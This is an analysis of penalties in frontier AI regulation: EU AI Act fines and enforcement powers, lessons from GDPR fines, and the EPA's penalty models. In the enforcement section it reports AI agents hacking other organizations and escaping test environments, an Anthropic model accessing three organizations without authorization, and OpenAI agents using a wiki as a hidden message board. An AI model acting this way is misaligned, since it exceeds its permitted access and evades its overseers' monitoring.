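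But turnover is a poor measure of what a company gains by breaking the law. Christoph calculates that the ceiling for Alphabet, Google's parent company, would exceed €9 billion, mostly because of revenue that has little to do with frontier models. If Google and the imaginary developer each stood to gain $60 million by skipping the same test, and each had a 30% chance of being caught, a $200 million fine would deter both. The Commission can set Google's fine far below the ceiling, but it doesn't have to, so Google's lawyers have to consider the worst case.

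For a well-funded laboratory with few customers, by contrast, the AI Act's maximum fine is too low, and SB 1047's formula would have worked better. A laboratory with €100 million in revenue and a $1 billion training run would face a fine of at most €15 million under the AI Act, compared with $100 million for a first violation under SB 1047.

Revenue can also change a great deal during a long investigation. Article 101 doesn't state whether the "preceding" year is the one before the violation or the one before the decision. EU competition law uses the year before the decision. If the AI Act works the same way and the imaginary developer's revenue triples during a two-year case, the ceiling rises from $600 million to $1.8 billion.

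An important advantage of the AI Act over the US state laws is that the EU can impose large fines without giving developers the same reason to weaken their published plans. Under the state laws, higher fines would encourage developers to promise less. The AI Act itself requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft, so a developer that skips its evaluation breaks the law even if it never promised to do one.

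### From an information request to a withdrawal

The European Commission's *Article 91*, *Article 92* and *Article 93* set out what the Commission can do apart from imposing a fine:

| Step | What the Commission can do | When |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Information request (Article 91) | Demand documents and other information | When it needs them to assess compliance |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | Test the model or appoint experts to do so, with access to source code if needed | When the information is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk |
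| Requested measures (Article 93) | Require the developer to comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model | When necessary and appropriate; an order to reduce a risk also requires an evaluation that raised serious concern |

The AI Office can hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer before each step. The Commission can fine the developer before the Office has completed all three steps, and a false answer to the first request is sufficient grounds for a fine.

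The Commission's AI Office can evaluate a model to investigate whether it is dangerous, which goes well beyond anything in the US state laws. An Illinois auditor, for example, will check only whether a company kept its promises. The implementing regulation lets the Commission request the model's weights and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also require the developer to turn off logging that would show what the evaluators were testing, which makes it harder to prepare a model for the test.

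The Commission has five years from the end of a violation to impose a fine, and each formal step in an investigation restarts that period, up to ten years in total. A developer that hides a skipped test could therefore still be fined if an employee reports it years later, perhaps after leaving for a competitor.

The implementing regulation allows the Commission to keep a model off the market in an emergency, even before opening proceedings, if there is a risk of serious damage and early evidence of a violation. A developer might challenge this in court, because the Act's articles on general-purpose models don't mention interim measures. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already allows it to request a restriction.

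Withdrawal could cost more than the largest fine. If a quarter of the imaginary developer's revenue comes from the EU and all of it depends on one model, the developer loses about $417 million in sales for each month off the EU market. Six weeks would cost almost as much as the maximum fine of $600 million.

Enforcing a withdrawal could be difficult for the same reason. The Commission "requests" the measure and can fine a developer that refuses, but a $600 million fine equals only 44 days of the developer's European revenue. Daily penalties would help, but Article 101 authorizes only fines, although it mentions a "periodic penalty payment" in its list of factors. The 2026 amendments let the AI Office impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for AI systems it supervises, including products a company builds on its own model. For the imaginary developer, that is about $2.7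 million a day, compared with European sales of $13.7 million a day. The penalty would be a larger share of profit than of sales, and few large companies would openly defy a regulator, but the fines alone might not make a developer comply.

### Ending a case with commitments

A developer can also end a case by promising to reduce a systemic risk. If it offers this during a structured dialogue, the Commission can make the promise binding and declare that there are no further grounds for action. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies often settle by changing their behavior, without a finding that they broke the law.

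The Digital Services Act has a similar procedure, which produced a quick result in 2024. In April, the Commission opened a case against TikTok Lite, an app that rewarded users for watching videos, and threatened to suspend the rewards. TikTok suspended them itself within days. It also promised to withdraw them from the EU, and the Commission made that promise binding in August, closing the case after 105 days without a fine.

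Commitments can remove a danger years before a contested fine would, but they do little to deter the first violation. If the imaginary developer could always end a case by promising to test its models properly in future, it would keep the $60 million from its early release even when caught. The threat of a fine deters violations only if the Commission sometimes refuses such offers, especially from developers that knew they were breaking the law.

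The wording covers only promises to reduce systemic risks, which limits the problem somewhat. It isn't clear that a developer could use it to settle a case about a false answer or a late incident report. If a developer breaks a binding commitment, the Commission can reopen the proceedings, but Article 101 doesn't list breaking a commitment as grounds for a fine, although the 2026 amendments do so for AI systems.

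### The Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary document that describes in more detail how developers can meet the Act's requirements. For example, it asks them to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning about it. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed it, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). X signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta didn't sign.

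Christoph reports that the Commission, in its guidelines, promises "increased trust" to developers that sign the Code and warns other companies to expect more information requests and more detailed questions. Euronews (2025) also reported that the Commission warned of closer scrutiny for companies that don't sign. Signing therefore saves a company legal and administrative work, and the Code gives it a clearer idea of what the Commission will accept.

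Lighter scrutiny makes sense only if companies that sign are more likely to comply. If signing lowered the imaginary developer's chance of being caught from 0.3 to 0.2, the fine needed to deter the early release would rise from $200 million to $300 million, still only half the ceiling. The lower chance of being caught would also give a company planning to break the rules a reason to sign. The Commission can avoid this by asking signatories fewer routine questions while testing their models just as often.

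Anthropic's dealings with the Commission over its Mythos model show that a signature doesn't guarantee cooperation. The EU asked for access for months before the company agreed in June 2026, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. OpenAI had offered the Commission access to a new model sooner. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* quotes Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier as saying it would use the powers it would gain in August to get access to Mythos "if needed". Anthropic agreed before those powers took effect and might have done so without them, but a company that expects to face a fine in two months for refusing gains little by holding out.

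### The first four months of enforcement

The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes "technical compliance dialogues" with developers as the AI Office's "first tool of choice", with formal powers reserved for cases where dialogue is not sufficient. The Office had held such dialogues for a year before it could fine anyone.

The AI Office sent its first formal information requests on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. They were titled "Simple request for information", which in some EU laws means an answer is optional. Article 91 makes no such exception, so a developer that ignored a request would risk a fine.

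*EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that more than 30 providers received requests about safety and security, copyright and transparency. The requests went mainly to companies that were not already in informal contact with the Office. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, gave a similar explanation, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). The companies with the least contact therefore faced formal questions first, while OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had hacked other organizations in tests, were still in talks.

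That had changed by October 14, when Virkkunen disclosed that the Office had sent requests to both companies. It had found the documents they provided voluntarily insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. The requests concerned OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face and an Anthropic model's unauthorized access to three organizations. By late November the Commission had also asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, what the companies had changed, and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

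The Commission has also publicly mentioned its strongest power, which is to restrict, withdraw or recall models. Cornelißen reports that on September 11, when a journalist asked about OpenAI's agents, Regnier replied that the Commission could do this "in extreme cases". In early December, the Commission had not announced any proceedings under Article 101, and commitments, fines and withdrawals all remained hypothetical.

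One of OpenAI's incident reports could become an early test of the Act's fines. OpenAI confirmed on September 5 that its agents had used an Austrian wiki as a message board, and the Commission confirmed two days later that it had received a report. The Act requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay". Cornelißen cites reporting that OpenAI's leaders had known about this for weeks, but Regnier wouldn't say when the report arrived. Late reporting is easy to prove, and even a fine far below the maximum would deter it.

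It is less clear whether the Act covers the attacks themselves. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) raises the question of whether it applies to models that escape from a test environment, and *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. A developer could argue that this exclusion covers an unreleased model in a hacking test. That argument is weaker if the model was already on sale. At least one duty also applies before a model goes on the market, because developers must notify the Commission when they know they are building one of the most advanced models. If the exclusion covers internal tests, the threat of a fine of up to 3% of turnover won't deter developers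 from running them carelessly.

Staffing limits how much the Office can check. Soares reports that it has 145 employees. Of these, 34 work on regulation and compliance, roughly one for each of the more than 30 providers the Office has to question, and 38 work on AI safety. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives a similar figure for the unit that evaluates models. The Commission has asked for 38 more employees in the 2027 budget. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a research group, told Soares that about 35 people work on enforcement and that they should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models.

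Concentrating on a few developers would raise the chance of catching the violations that matter most, but the Office would have to do more than ask questions. Uuk reports that civil society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament pointed out in an open letter that the strictest duties depend on what developers say about themselves. They asked the EU to build the capacity to check those claims and to use all its powers, up to fines and removal from the market. The Office has made some progress without formal proceedings. By September 10, the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Cornelißen.

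### What the Digital Services Act suggests about speed and size

The Digital Services Act is the closest precedent, because the Commission enforces it directly against very large platforms and can fine them up to 6% of worldwide turnover. Its duties began to apply to those platforms in August 2023. The Commission opened its first case, against X, on December 18, 2023, and fined the company €120 million almost two years later, on December 5, 2025. At the same pace, proceedings opened under the AI Act in early 2027 would lead to a fine in early 2029, by which time the developer might have replaced the model several times.

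The fine covered three violations: misleading "verified" badges, a poor archive of advertisements, and obstacles to researchers who wanted data. The Commission said it had considered the violations' nature, gravity for EU users, and duration, which are almost the same factors that Article 101 lists.

X doesn't publish its accounts, so outsiders can only estimate how close the fine came to the ceiling. If its turnover was €2.5 billion, the ceiling was €150 million and the fine was 80% of it. If the Commission had also counted Elon Musk's other companies, as it had reportedly considered doing, the ceiling would have been several times higher. The question of which companies' turnover to count could also arise under the AI Act when a developer belongs to a larger group.

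Another recent fine was much further below its maximum. In July 2026 the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under the Digital Markets Act, a competition law that allows fines of up to 10% of turnover. Based on Christoph's figure for Alphabet, the fine was less than 0.3% of turnover and less than 3% of the maximum.

For the imaginary developer, a fine at 80% of the AI Act's ceiling would be $480 million. At a detection probability of 0.3, the expected penalty would be $144 million, easily enough to deter the early release. A fine of 0.3% of turnover would be $60 million, with an expected penalty of $18 million, and the developer would go ahead. To deter the developer, the Commission would have to impose a fine of at least 1% of turnover, a third of the ceiling.

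Politics might keep fines lower than that. After the Google decision, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies, as Soares reports, and threatened to retaliate. A developer might reasonably expect the Commission to hesitate before imposing a large fine on another American company, or to prefer commitments from the company instead. The Commission would then have to enforce the law more often, or impose smaller fines more quickly, to deter developers as much.

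The Commission has at least continued to bring cases. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* notes that it opened another investigation of X in January 2026, over sexualized images made with the company's Grok chatbot. The law firm Sorainen's *European Legal Update* (2026) describes a July decision that ordered the shopping site AliExpress to submit a plan for complying with the Digital Services Act, and a preliminary finding that the retailer Temu had failed to answer several information requests. The Temu case is a useful warning for AI developers because the Commission treated the failure to answer as a possible violation in itself.

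### Do the fines keep AI models out of Europe?

Critics of turnover-based fines argue that they encourage developers to release products elsewhere first. In theory, this could happen even to a careful developer, because releasing a product in Europe risks a fine based on worldwide revenue, however little the product earns there. If the imaginary developer thinks that a new model adds a 2% chance of a wrongful $600 million fine, the expected cost is $12 million. It would then withhold a specialized model that would earn only $8 million in Europe. If the fine were 3% of its $5 billion in European revenue, the expected cost would be $3 million and it would release the model.

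By the same reasoning, fines are unlikely to drive a large developer out of Europe, since $12 million is tiny compared with $5 billion in sales. The 2% chance of a maximum fine is also probably too high an estimate, because the Commission must prove at least negligence and the company can appeal.

Companies have delayed or withheld several AI products in the EU, but the best-known examples involve other laws:

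| Product | What happened in the EU | Main legal issue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google's Bard chatbot | Arrived in July 2023, two months after a release in 180 other countries and territories | Data protection |
| Meta's AI assistant | Paused in June 2024, launched in March 2025 | Data protection, especially training on users' public posts |
| Meta's image-reading Llama models | License excluded EU developers from September 2024 | Data protection, though Meta publicly blamed "unpredictable" regulation |
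| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | Arrived in spring 2025, about five months after the US release | The Digital Markets Act's rules on compatibility with competitors' products |

All of these decisions came before the Commission could fine anyone under Article 101, so they aren't evidence of that article's effects. They are still relevant because data protection law and the Digital Markets Act also cap fines at a percentage of worldwide turnover, and their caps are higher than Article 101's.

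The evidence that a law caused a delay is strongest for Apple. The company offered the same features in English on Macs in the EU months before it offered them on iPhones, and the Digital Markets Act's rules for Apple's phones didn't apply to its computers. But the iPhone release coincided with support for French, German and other European languages, so the law may not have caused the whole delay. Companies that are lobbying to change a law also have a reason to blame it for delays.

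In three of the four cases the product eventually arrived, although the maximum fines hadn't changed. This suggests that uncertainty about what the law allowed mattered more than the size of the fines. Larger fines do make it more expensive to misread an unclear law, but clearer rules can shorten a delay without weakening the penalty for deliberate violations. For the AI Act, the Code of Practice and early dialogues could provide some of that clarity.

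A delay does not always harm society either. If a developer postpones a European release by a month to finish an evaluation that the Act requires, the law is working as intended. Society loses when a safe and useful product never arrives or sits unused while lawyers argue about a rule.

European access to a model can also depend on decisions made outside Europe. Cornelißen cites US restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 as an example of how quickly a model can become unavailable. The transition period may hide some of the AI Act's effects for now. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (WSGR), models released before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply, so developers don't yet have to decide whether older models are worth keeping on the European market.

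## European data protection law: what large fines did to compliance and innovation

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs how organizations collect, store and use personal data about people in the EU. Since May 2018, national regulators have been able to fine companies that break it up to 4% of their worldwide turnover or €20 million, whichever is higher. Outside competition law, no other turnover-based fines have applied to technology companies for as long, so the GDPR can provide evidence about the similar fines that the AI Act allows but the Commission has not yet imposed.

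### How much regulators imposed and collected

European regulators had announced about €7.1 billion in fines by January 2026, including €1.2 billion in the previous year, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *GDPR fines and data breach survey* (2026). Nine of the ten largest went to big technology companies. Most fines are far smaller. Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues (2024), in *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*, collected 1,730 published fines and found that a quarter were under €2,000. In Ireland, which handles many of the largest cases because US technology companies have their European headquarters there, the median fine was €125,000.

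The five largest fines were well below the legal maximum:

| Company and year | Subject | Fine | Approximate share of the 4% ceiling | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meta, 2023 | Data transfers to the US | €1.2 billion | 27% | Under appeal in April 2026 |
| Amazon, 2021 | Targeted advertising | €746 million | 6% | Annulled in March 2026 |
| TikTok, 2025 | Data transfers to China | €530 million | 9% | Court upheld the company's liability in 2026 |
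| Meta (Instagram), 2022 | Children's data | €405 million | 10% | Under appeal in April 2026 |
| Google, 2026 | Location data | €403 million | 3% | Challenged in November 2026 |

The shares are rough because they depend on exchange rates and, for TikTok's privately held parent company, on press reports of its revenue. The GDPR ceiling for the imaginary developer would be $800 million, and the $200 million fine needed to deter its early release is a quarter of that. Only Meta's record fine reached a quarter of the ceiling. A fine at 3% of the ceiling, like Google's, would be $24 million, which would be too small to deter the developer from releasing early.

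Large cases also take years. Google's fine of September 2026 followed complaints from as early as 2018, according to The Irish Times' *Google fine of more than €400m a win for data protection watchdogs* (2026). LinkedIn received a €310 million fine in October 2024, and two years later The Irish Times' *Supreme Court to hear appeal on preliminary issues arising in LinkedIn challenge* (2026) reported that the parties were still arguing preliminary questions.

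Ireland can't collect a fine until a court confirms it, and an appeal puts collection on hold. The country's Data Protection Commission had issued 35 fines by April 2026, according to its published list. It had collected 20 of the 23 fines below €1 million, mostly from public bodies and smaller organizations. The 12 larger fines were all against technology companies, and the Commission had collected only one, €17 million from Meta. The other 11 were under appeal and made up more than 99% of the €4.04 billion total. After the Google decision, the total rose to about €4.5 billion, of which companies had paid barely €20 million (The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026)).

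A fine costs a developer less if it is paid later. If the imaginary developer earns 8% a year on its capital, a $200 million fine paid five years later without interest costs it the equivalent of $136 million today. If it also sees a one-in-four chance that a court will annul the fine, the expected cost falls to $102 million. A regulator would then need to impose about $390 million to deter the early release, which is nearly half the GDPR ceiling.

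This problem should be smaller under the AI Act, because an appeal to the EU courts against a Commission fine doesn't automatically suspend payment. Companies that appeal usually pay provisionally or provide a bank guarantee.

A fine can still be overturned on appeal, as Amazon's was. Luxembourg's regulator, the CNPD (2026), reports that the court upheld almost all of its findings but annulled the fine because of a later ruling by the EU's top court. Under that ruling, a regulator has to consider whether the company was at least negligent, which the CNPD had not done. It must now reconsider the penalty, almost seven years after the investigation began. The Commission is less likely to miss this step under the AI Act, which explicitly states that the company must have been at least negligent.

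### What companies changed

Some companies changed their conduct long before paying anything. Amazon had complied with the CNPD's order by the time of the court hearing, so the regulator got the change it wanted even though it lost the fine. Google had already changed several practices when Ireland fined it over location data. Neither case shows how much the prospect of a fine contributed, because both companies also faced orders, bad publicity and private complaints.

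Meta's record fine came with an order to suspend data transfers to the US within five months. Before the deadline, a new EU–US arrangement made such transfers lawful, so Meta never had to stop them. Meta and its subsidiary WhatsApp account for nine of the Irish fines. Ireland opened all nine inquiries before it imposed the first of those fines in August 2021, so they don't show whether Meta became more careful after being fined.

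The best evidence that a fine can change how other companies behave comes from cookie banners, the notices that ask website visitors to accept tracking. In December 2021 the French regulator, CNIL, fined Google and Meta because their banners made tracking harder to refuse than to accept. It acted under a French cookie law that relies on the GDPR's definition of consent. Google then redesigned its banner across the EU.

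*A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance* (Dimova, Toubiana and colleagues, 2026) used web archives to reconstruct what 11,364 websites in 30 countries showed visitors between 2018 and 2024. Among sites that displayed a banner throughout, the share with a reject button rose from 3% to 31%. In France, 16% of sites started to comply by March 2022 and another 22% by September. CNIL, the French data protection regulator, had published a recommendation in 2020 and ended its grace period in March 2021, but neither step produced a similar rise.

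This looks like deterrence, although the French result comes from only 81 websites, and one of the researchers works for CNIL. Compliance also rose elsewhere in 2022. The French fines could have caused that too, or it could have been something else, such as complaints by the privacy group noyb.

Comparing countries gives less support to large fines. Compliance correlated more strongly with whether the regulator had published guidance (0.62) than with the number of enforcement cases (0.42). France imposed €645 million in cookie fines, and 42% of its sites had a reject button by 2024. Denmark reached 61% with no recorded fines, and Slovakia reached 43% with neither cases nor guidance. Guidance may work better where companies expect the regulator to enforce it, which would explain why French websites ignored it until the fines. It's also possible that countries that care more about privacy have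 both more guidance and better compliance.

Direct warnings worked quickly too. In May 2021 noyb sent complaints to 500 websites that used the same supplier of cookie banners, and by August 42% had fixed the problems without being fined first. A letter that names the site and the violation probably raises the owner's perceived chance of punishment much more than a fine on Google does.

Companies responded most clearly where a regulator had ruled on a specific design. *Using Salient Object Detection to Identify Manipulative Cookie Banners that Circumvent GDPR* (2025) also links the spread of reject buttons to the French fines, but finds that questionable designs can become popular where no ruling exists. One example is a close button that doesn't make clear whether the visitor has agreed to tracking. The study also found "cookie paywalls", which typically ask visitors to accept tracking or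 pay, on 6.3% of EU websites, compared with 0.7% in an earlier study that used a different sample.

Public exposure of a violation can cost a company more than the fine. *GDPR* (2024), a study of workers' experience of the law, cites research by Ford and colleagues that found share prices fell by about 1% in the three days around a fine, a loss in market value far larger than the fine. For a company worth $300 billion, a 1% fall is $3 billion, enough to deter most of the violations considered so far. But researchers disagree about whether such losses last, and investors may be reacting to the business a company will have to give up as well as the damage to its reputation.

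Some evidence suggests that the law reduced harm. Accounting Today's *Study finds GDPR reduced value but increased cybersecurity* describes research finding that companies subject to the GDPR lost market value when it became enforceable but suffered fewer data breaches in the long term. Reports of breaches nevertheless rose from 363 a day to 443 in the latest year of DLA Piper's survey. The firm couldn't identify the cause but suggested more cyberattacks and greater awareness of reporting duties. It also noted that notifications had "inundated" regulators, who wanted to focus on the serious ones.

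### Apps that disappeared

A striking estimate of harm to innovation comes from *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022), which tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared when the GDPR took effect, and the rate of new launches fell by 47%. Launches of apps that went on to reach 10,000 or 100,000 installations fell by nearly as much, so at least some of the missing apps would have found users. Using an economic model, the paper estimates that consumers would eventually lose 32% of the benefit they get from apps.

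The study had no comparison group of apps outside the law's reach, because an app from any country can have European users. Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) replied that it had missed a more likely cause of the disappearances, which was Google's removal of outdated and low-quality apps from its store at about the same time. More than 116,000 apps disappeared on a single day almost two months before the GDPR applied. Apple's store, which was subject to the same law, had no similar drop.

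Janßen and colleagues concluded that Google's policy changes came too early or too late to explain the exits, but the Oxford researchers argue that Janßen and colleagues overlooked the main purge. Apple's store is also an imperfect comparison, because Apple had always removed outdated apps and charged developers $99 a year, so it probably had fewer neglected apps to lose. Still, the Oxford reply makes it hard to attribute the loss of a third of all apps to the GDPR. The GDPR's role in the fall in launches is also uncertain, since Google was reviewing new apps more strictly.

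A survey of 650 German app developers in the same study provides more direct evidence of a chilling effect. One in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. More than a third said they didn't know enough about the law's details. One developer had removed several small apps "in order to minimize the risk" and because the legal situation was unclear. The survey reached only developers who were still in business, so it may understate the effect.

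### Venture investment and data

Jia, Jin and Wagman compared venture investment in the EU with investment in the US and the rest of the world in *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation*. After the law took effect in 2018, European companies made fewer deals and raised less money, with the largest declines among newer, data-related and consumer businesses. A sponsor's PR Newswire release about an early version of the research reported declines of 26% in the number of monthly deals and 34% in the average amount raised per deal, and said the long-run effect was unclear.

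Comparisons of this kind can exaggerate the damage if investors move their money to the benchmark group. Suppose the EU and the US each have 100 deals a month, and the GDPR leads investors to move ten from the EU to the US. The EU has lost 10% of its deals, but it now has 18% fewer than the US. Such comparisons can also understate the effect, because global companies sometimes apply European rules everywhere, as Garrett Johnson (2024) notes in a review of the economic research.

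*How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jia, Jin and colleagues, 2025) found that after May 2018 American investors took part in fewer European deals and moved toward companies closer to home. Joint deals with European lead investors offset part of the decline. This supports the earlier result and suggests how it came about, but the two studies cover the same period and share some authors, so this one isn't an independent replication.

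Demirer and colleagues used unusually detailed monthly records from a large cloud-computing provider to compare about 37,000 European and American companies, matching them by industry and earlier usage. Two years after the GDPR took effect, the European companies stored 26% less data and used 15% less computing power than if they had followed the American trend. The researchers estimate that the law raised the cost of data by 22%. Since data is a small part of most companies' costs, total production costs rose by only about 0.6% for software companies and 0.1% for manufacturers, but the increase comes to €18 billion a year across the industries they studied.

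Part of this decline is what the GDPR was meant to achieve. A company that deletes customer records it doesn't need stores less data, and its customers are safer if someone breaks into its systems. The estimate doesn't distinguish this company from one that gave up a useful medical or commercial project. It also excludes effects on innovation, which could be larger than the change in production costs.

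### Fines or duties

None of these studies isolates the effect of the fines. The GDPR's duties and its 4% ceiling on fines took effect on the same day, so comparing companies before and after that day measures their combined effect. For example, the 22% rise in the cost of data includes the costs of stronger security, record-keeping and handling customers' requests for their data, as well as expected penalties.

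An app that earns €500 a year illustrates the difficulty. If legal advice cost €600, its developer would close it even if the law had no fines, so lower fines wouldn't save it. The developer would also close it if the law cost nothing to follow but carried a one-in-20,000 chance of a mistaken €20 million fine, because the expected cost would be €1,000. Cheaper compliance wouldn't save the app in that case. Since actual fines on small businesses are often a few thousand euros or less, the developer would be closing the app for fear of something that hardly ever happens.

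Researchers could isolate the effect of fines by comparing companies with identical duties but different expected penalties. The GDPR nearly allows this comparison because enforcement varies widely between countries. Johnson's review cites several studies in which effects varied with how strict companies thought their national regulator was. He also suggests that foreign companies may be especially wary of fines based on global revenue when only part of that revenue comes from Europe. Both points suggest that penalties matter, but stricter regulators may also interpret the duties more strictly, which could explain some of the differences between countries.

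*The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation* (2024) compared European and other traffic to the same 1,104 websites before and after the French regulator CNIL fined Google in early 2019. After the fine, European traffic fell by a further 5.1% relative to other traffic. The fall was no larger in France, which fits the idea that the fine made enforcement more credible across Europe. However, the study examined a single event and didn't account for the possibility that the two groups' traffic was already following different trends, so it can't show that the fine caused the fall.

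### Which findings apply to frontier AI

The losses among small app developers and new ventures are weak evidence about the effects of California's, New York's and Illinois's AI laws. The GDPR applies even to restaurants and one-person businesses, whereas the state laws put their main duties and fines only on large frontier developers. Demirer and colleagues found that the GDPR raised data costs less for larger companies, as expected if a legal team costs about the same for a thousand customers as for a million. The findings are more relevant to the EU's AI Act, which sets no lower maximum fine for small developers of general-purpose models, and to start-ups that would lose access if a large developer withheld a model.

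There is much less evidence about the companies that frontier AI laws are mainly meant to control. Demirer and colleagues left out multinationals, because only some of their data falls under the GDPR and they can move work between continents. A large AI developer has the same options. An average across thousands of domestic firms can't predict whether OpenAI or Google would delay a European release, and past delays of AI products provide only a handful of cases as evidence.

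The cookie banner results apply best to violations that outsiders can see, such as failure to publish a safety framework. A fine for that would probably lead other developers to check their own websites. A fine for inadequate internal testing might do little to improve other developers' testing, because they couldn't easily tell what the regulator considered inadequate and the regulator couldn't easily tell whether they had improved.

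The Irish record also suggests that higher maximum fines lead to longer disputes. Organizations generally paid small fines and contested large ones. Meta, however, paid a €17 million fine, while WhatsApp contested one of €5.5 million, probably because that decision also threatened its legal basis for using customers' data. Similarly, an AI developer might pay a $1 million fine in California for a late report but spend years contesting a finding that its testing was inadequate, since that finding could affect every later model.

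## US pollution law: taking back the gain and rewarding disclosure

The GDPR and the EU AI Act tie the largest possible fine to a company's revenue. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) instead starts with the money a company gained by breaking the law, then adds a "gravity component" based on how serious the violation was. If the company finds and reports the violation itself, the EPA waives most or all of the gravity component. Pollution law also has the best evidence on how companies respond to fines, because economists have studied pollution fines for decades.

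### The gain from paying late

EPA (2005) calls taking back the violator's gain a cornerstone of its civil penalties, because otherwise a factory that bought pollution filters on time would be worse off than a competitor that didn't. A company can gain by delaying spending on pollution control, by avoiding it, or through what EPA calls an "illegal competitive advantage", such as the profit from selling a banned product. Since 1984, EPA staff negotiating settlements have used a computer model called BEN (short for "benefit") to calculate the gain from delayed and avoided spending. In a trial, a financial economist does the calculation instead, because it has to come from someone who can be cross-examined.

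Delay is worth something because the company can invest the money elsewhere in the meantime. Take a factory that should buy $10 million of equipment today but buys it two years late, and that earns 8% a year on its other investments. To pay for the late purchase, it needs to set aside only

$10 million / 1.08² = $8.57 million

today, so it is about $1.43 million better off before tax. BEN then adds the return on that gain up to the day the company pays the penalty. After two years, it comes to $1.66 million.

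Running costs are different because the factory never has to make up the payments it missed. If the equipment would have cost $500,000 a year to run, the factory saves another $890,000 in today's money. The full model also allows for inflation and for tax, which lowers the result because a company can usually deduct the cost of complying but not a civil penalty.

EPA's *RCRA Civil Penalty Policy* (2003), which covers hazardous waste, gives the formula for the whole penalty:

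penalty = gravity + multi-day component ± adjustments + economic benefit.

The gravity figure comes from a table that combines the violation's potential for harm with how far the company departed from the rule. The multi-day component raises the penalty if the violation continues.

At a 30% chance of detection, the factory's penalty has to exceed $4.8 million to deter the delay, so the gravity and multi-day components must add about $3.3 million. The formula has no separate term for the chance of detection, so it doesn't guarantee that these components will add that much.

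Pollution statutes cap penalties by the day. In January 2025, EPA's inflation adjustment set the maximum for each violation at $68,445 a day under the Clean Water Act and $124,426 a day under the Clean Air Act. Two years of violating the Clean Air Act could therefore cost up to $91 million, far more than the factory gained by paying late. Because the maximum grows daily, a company that has already missed a deadline has a reason to comply quickly. By contrast, if a court treats a late safety framework as a single violation, the developer's maximum fine does not increase with further delay.

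### When the gain is an early release

BEN would badly underestimate what an AI developer gains by postponing a safety evaluation. Suppose the imaginary developer should spend $5 million on an evaluation before it releases a model, but instead pays for it eight weeks after release. At 8% a year, paying late is worth about $59,000. If the developer never does the evaluation, it saves the whole $5 million. But the early release brings in $60 million, about a thousand times the value of paying late and twelve times the cost of the evaluation.

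The method suits factories better than frontier AI developers, because a factory that skips installing a filter mainly saves the price of the filter, while a developer that skips an evaluation may mainly save weeks of time.

EPA would have to treat the $60 million as an illegal competitive advantage. NEWMOA's *EcBen and BEN Model 2021* (2022), training slides from an association of waste officials in the northeastern states, calls such gains "wrongful profits" and places them outside the BEN model. EPA asked for comments on how to calculate them, concluded that a general model was infeasible, and considers them case by case. It also wrote a white paper on them, which the EPA Science Advisory Board (2005) reviewed. The 2024 version of BEN, available through EPA's *Penalty and Financial Models*, still covers only delayed and avoided spending.

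To calculate the gain from an early release, an expert would have to compare what the developer earned with what it would have earned by waiting. If the model came out eight weeks early, counting all the profit from those weeks would usually overstate the gain, because some customers would have bought the model later anyway. If the developer made $150 million in those weeks and would have made $90 million of it after a lawful release, the gain is $60 million. A company that expected a court to use its internal forecasts as evidence of that gain might stop writing them down.

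### The Audit Policy

EPA's 1995 Audit Policy rewards companies that find, report and fix their own violations. EPA sets nine conditions. The company must discover the violation through an audit or a compliance management system, not through monitoring the law already required. It must report the violation in writing within 21 days, before EPA or another regulator would probably have found out. It must also cooperate, prevent the violation from happening again, and usually correct it within 60 days.

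The remaining two conditions exclude some violations altogether. A company gets no discount if the same or a closely related violation occurred at the same facility in the past three years, or formed part of a pattern across its facilities in the past five. It also gets no discount if the violation caused serious harm, may have created an imminent and substantial danger, or broke an order or a settlement.

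A company that meets all nine conditions pays no gravity component. If it meets all of them except systematic discovery, for instance because an employee noticed the problem by chance, EPA cuts the gravity component by 75%. In both cases EPA can still take back the economic benefit. The law firm Kelley Drye (2025) reports that in the vast majority of disclosures EPA seeks only the economic benefit, and may waive it if it is insignificant. EPA also won't recommend criminal prosecution if the company meets the relevant conditions.

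Nearly 28,000 facilities disclosed violations between 1995 and 2020, according to EPA figures in the trade publication EHS Daily Advisor. EPA refused a penalty discount because of serious harm or danger fewer than a dozen times. The number of violations that companies kept to themselves is unknown. EPA now processes the more routine disclosures automatically.

### Why a discount need not weaken deterrence

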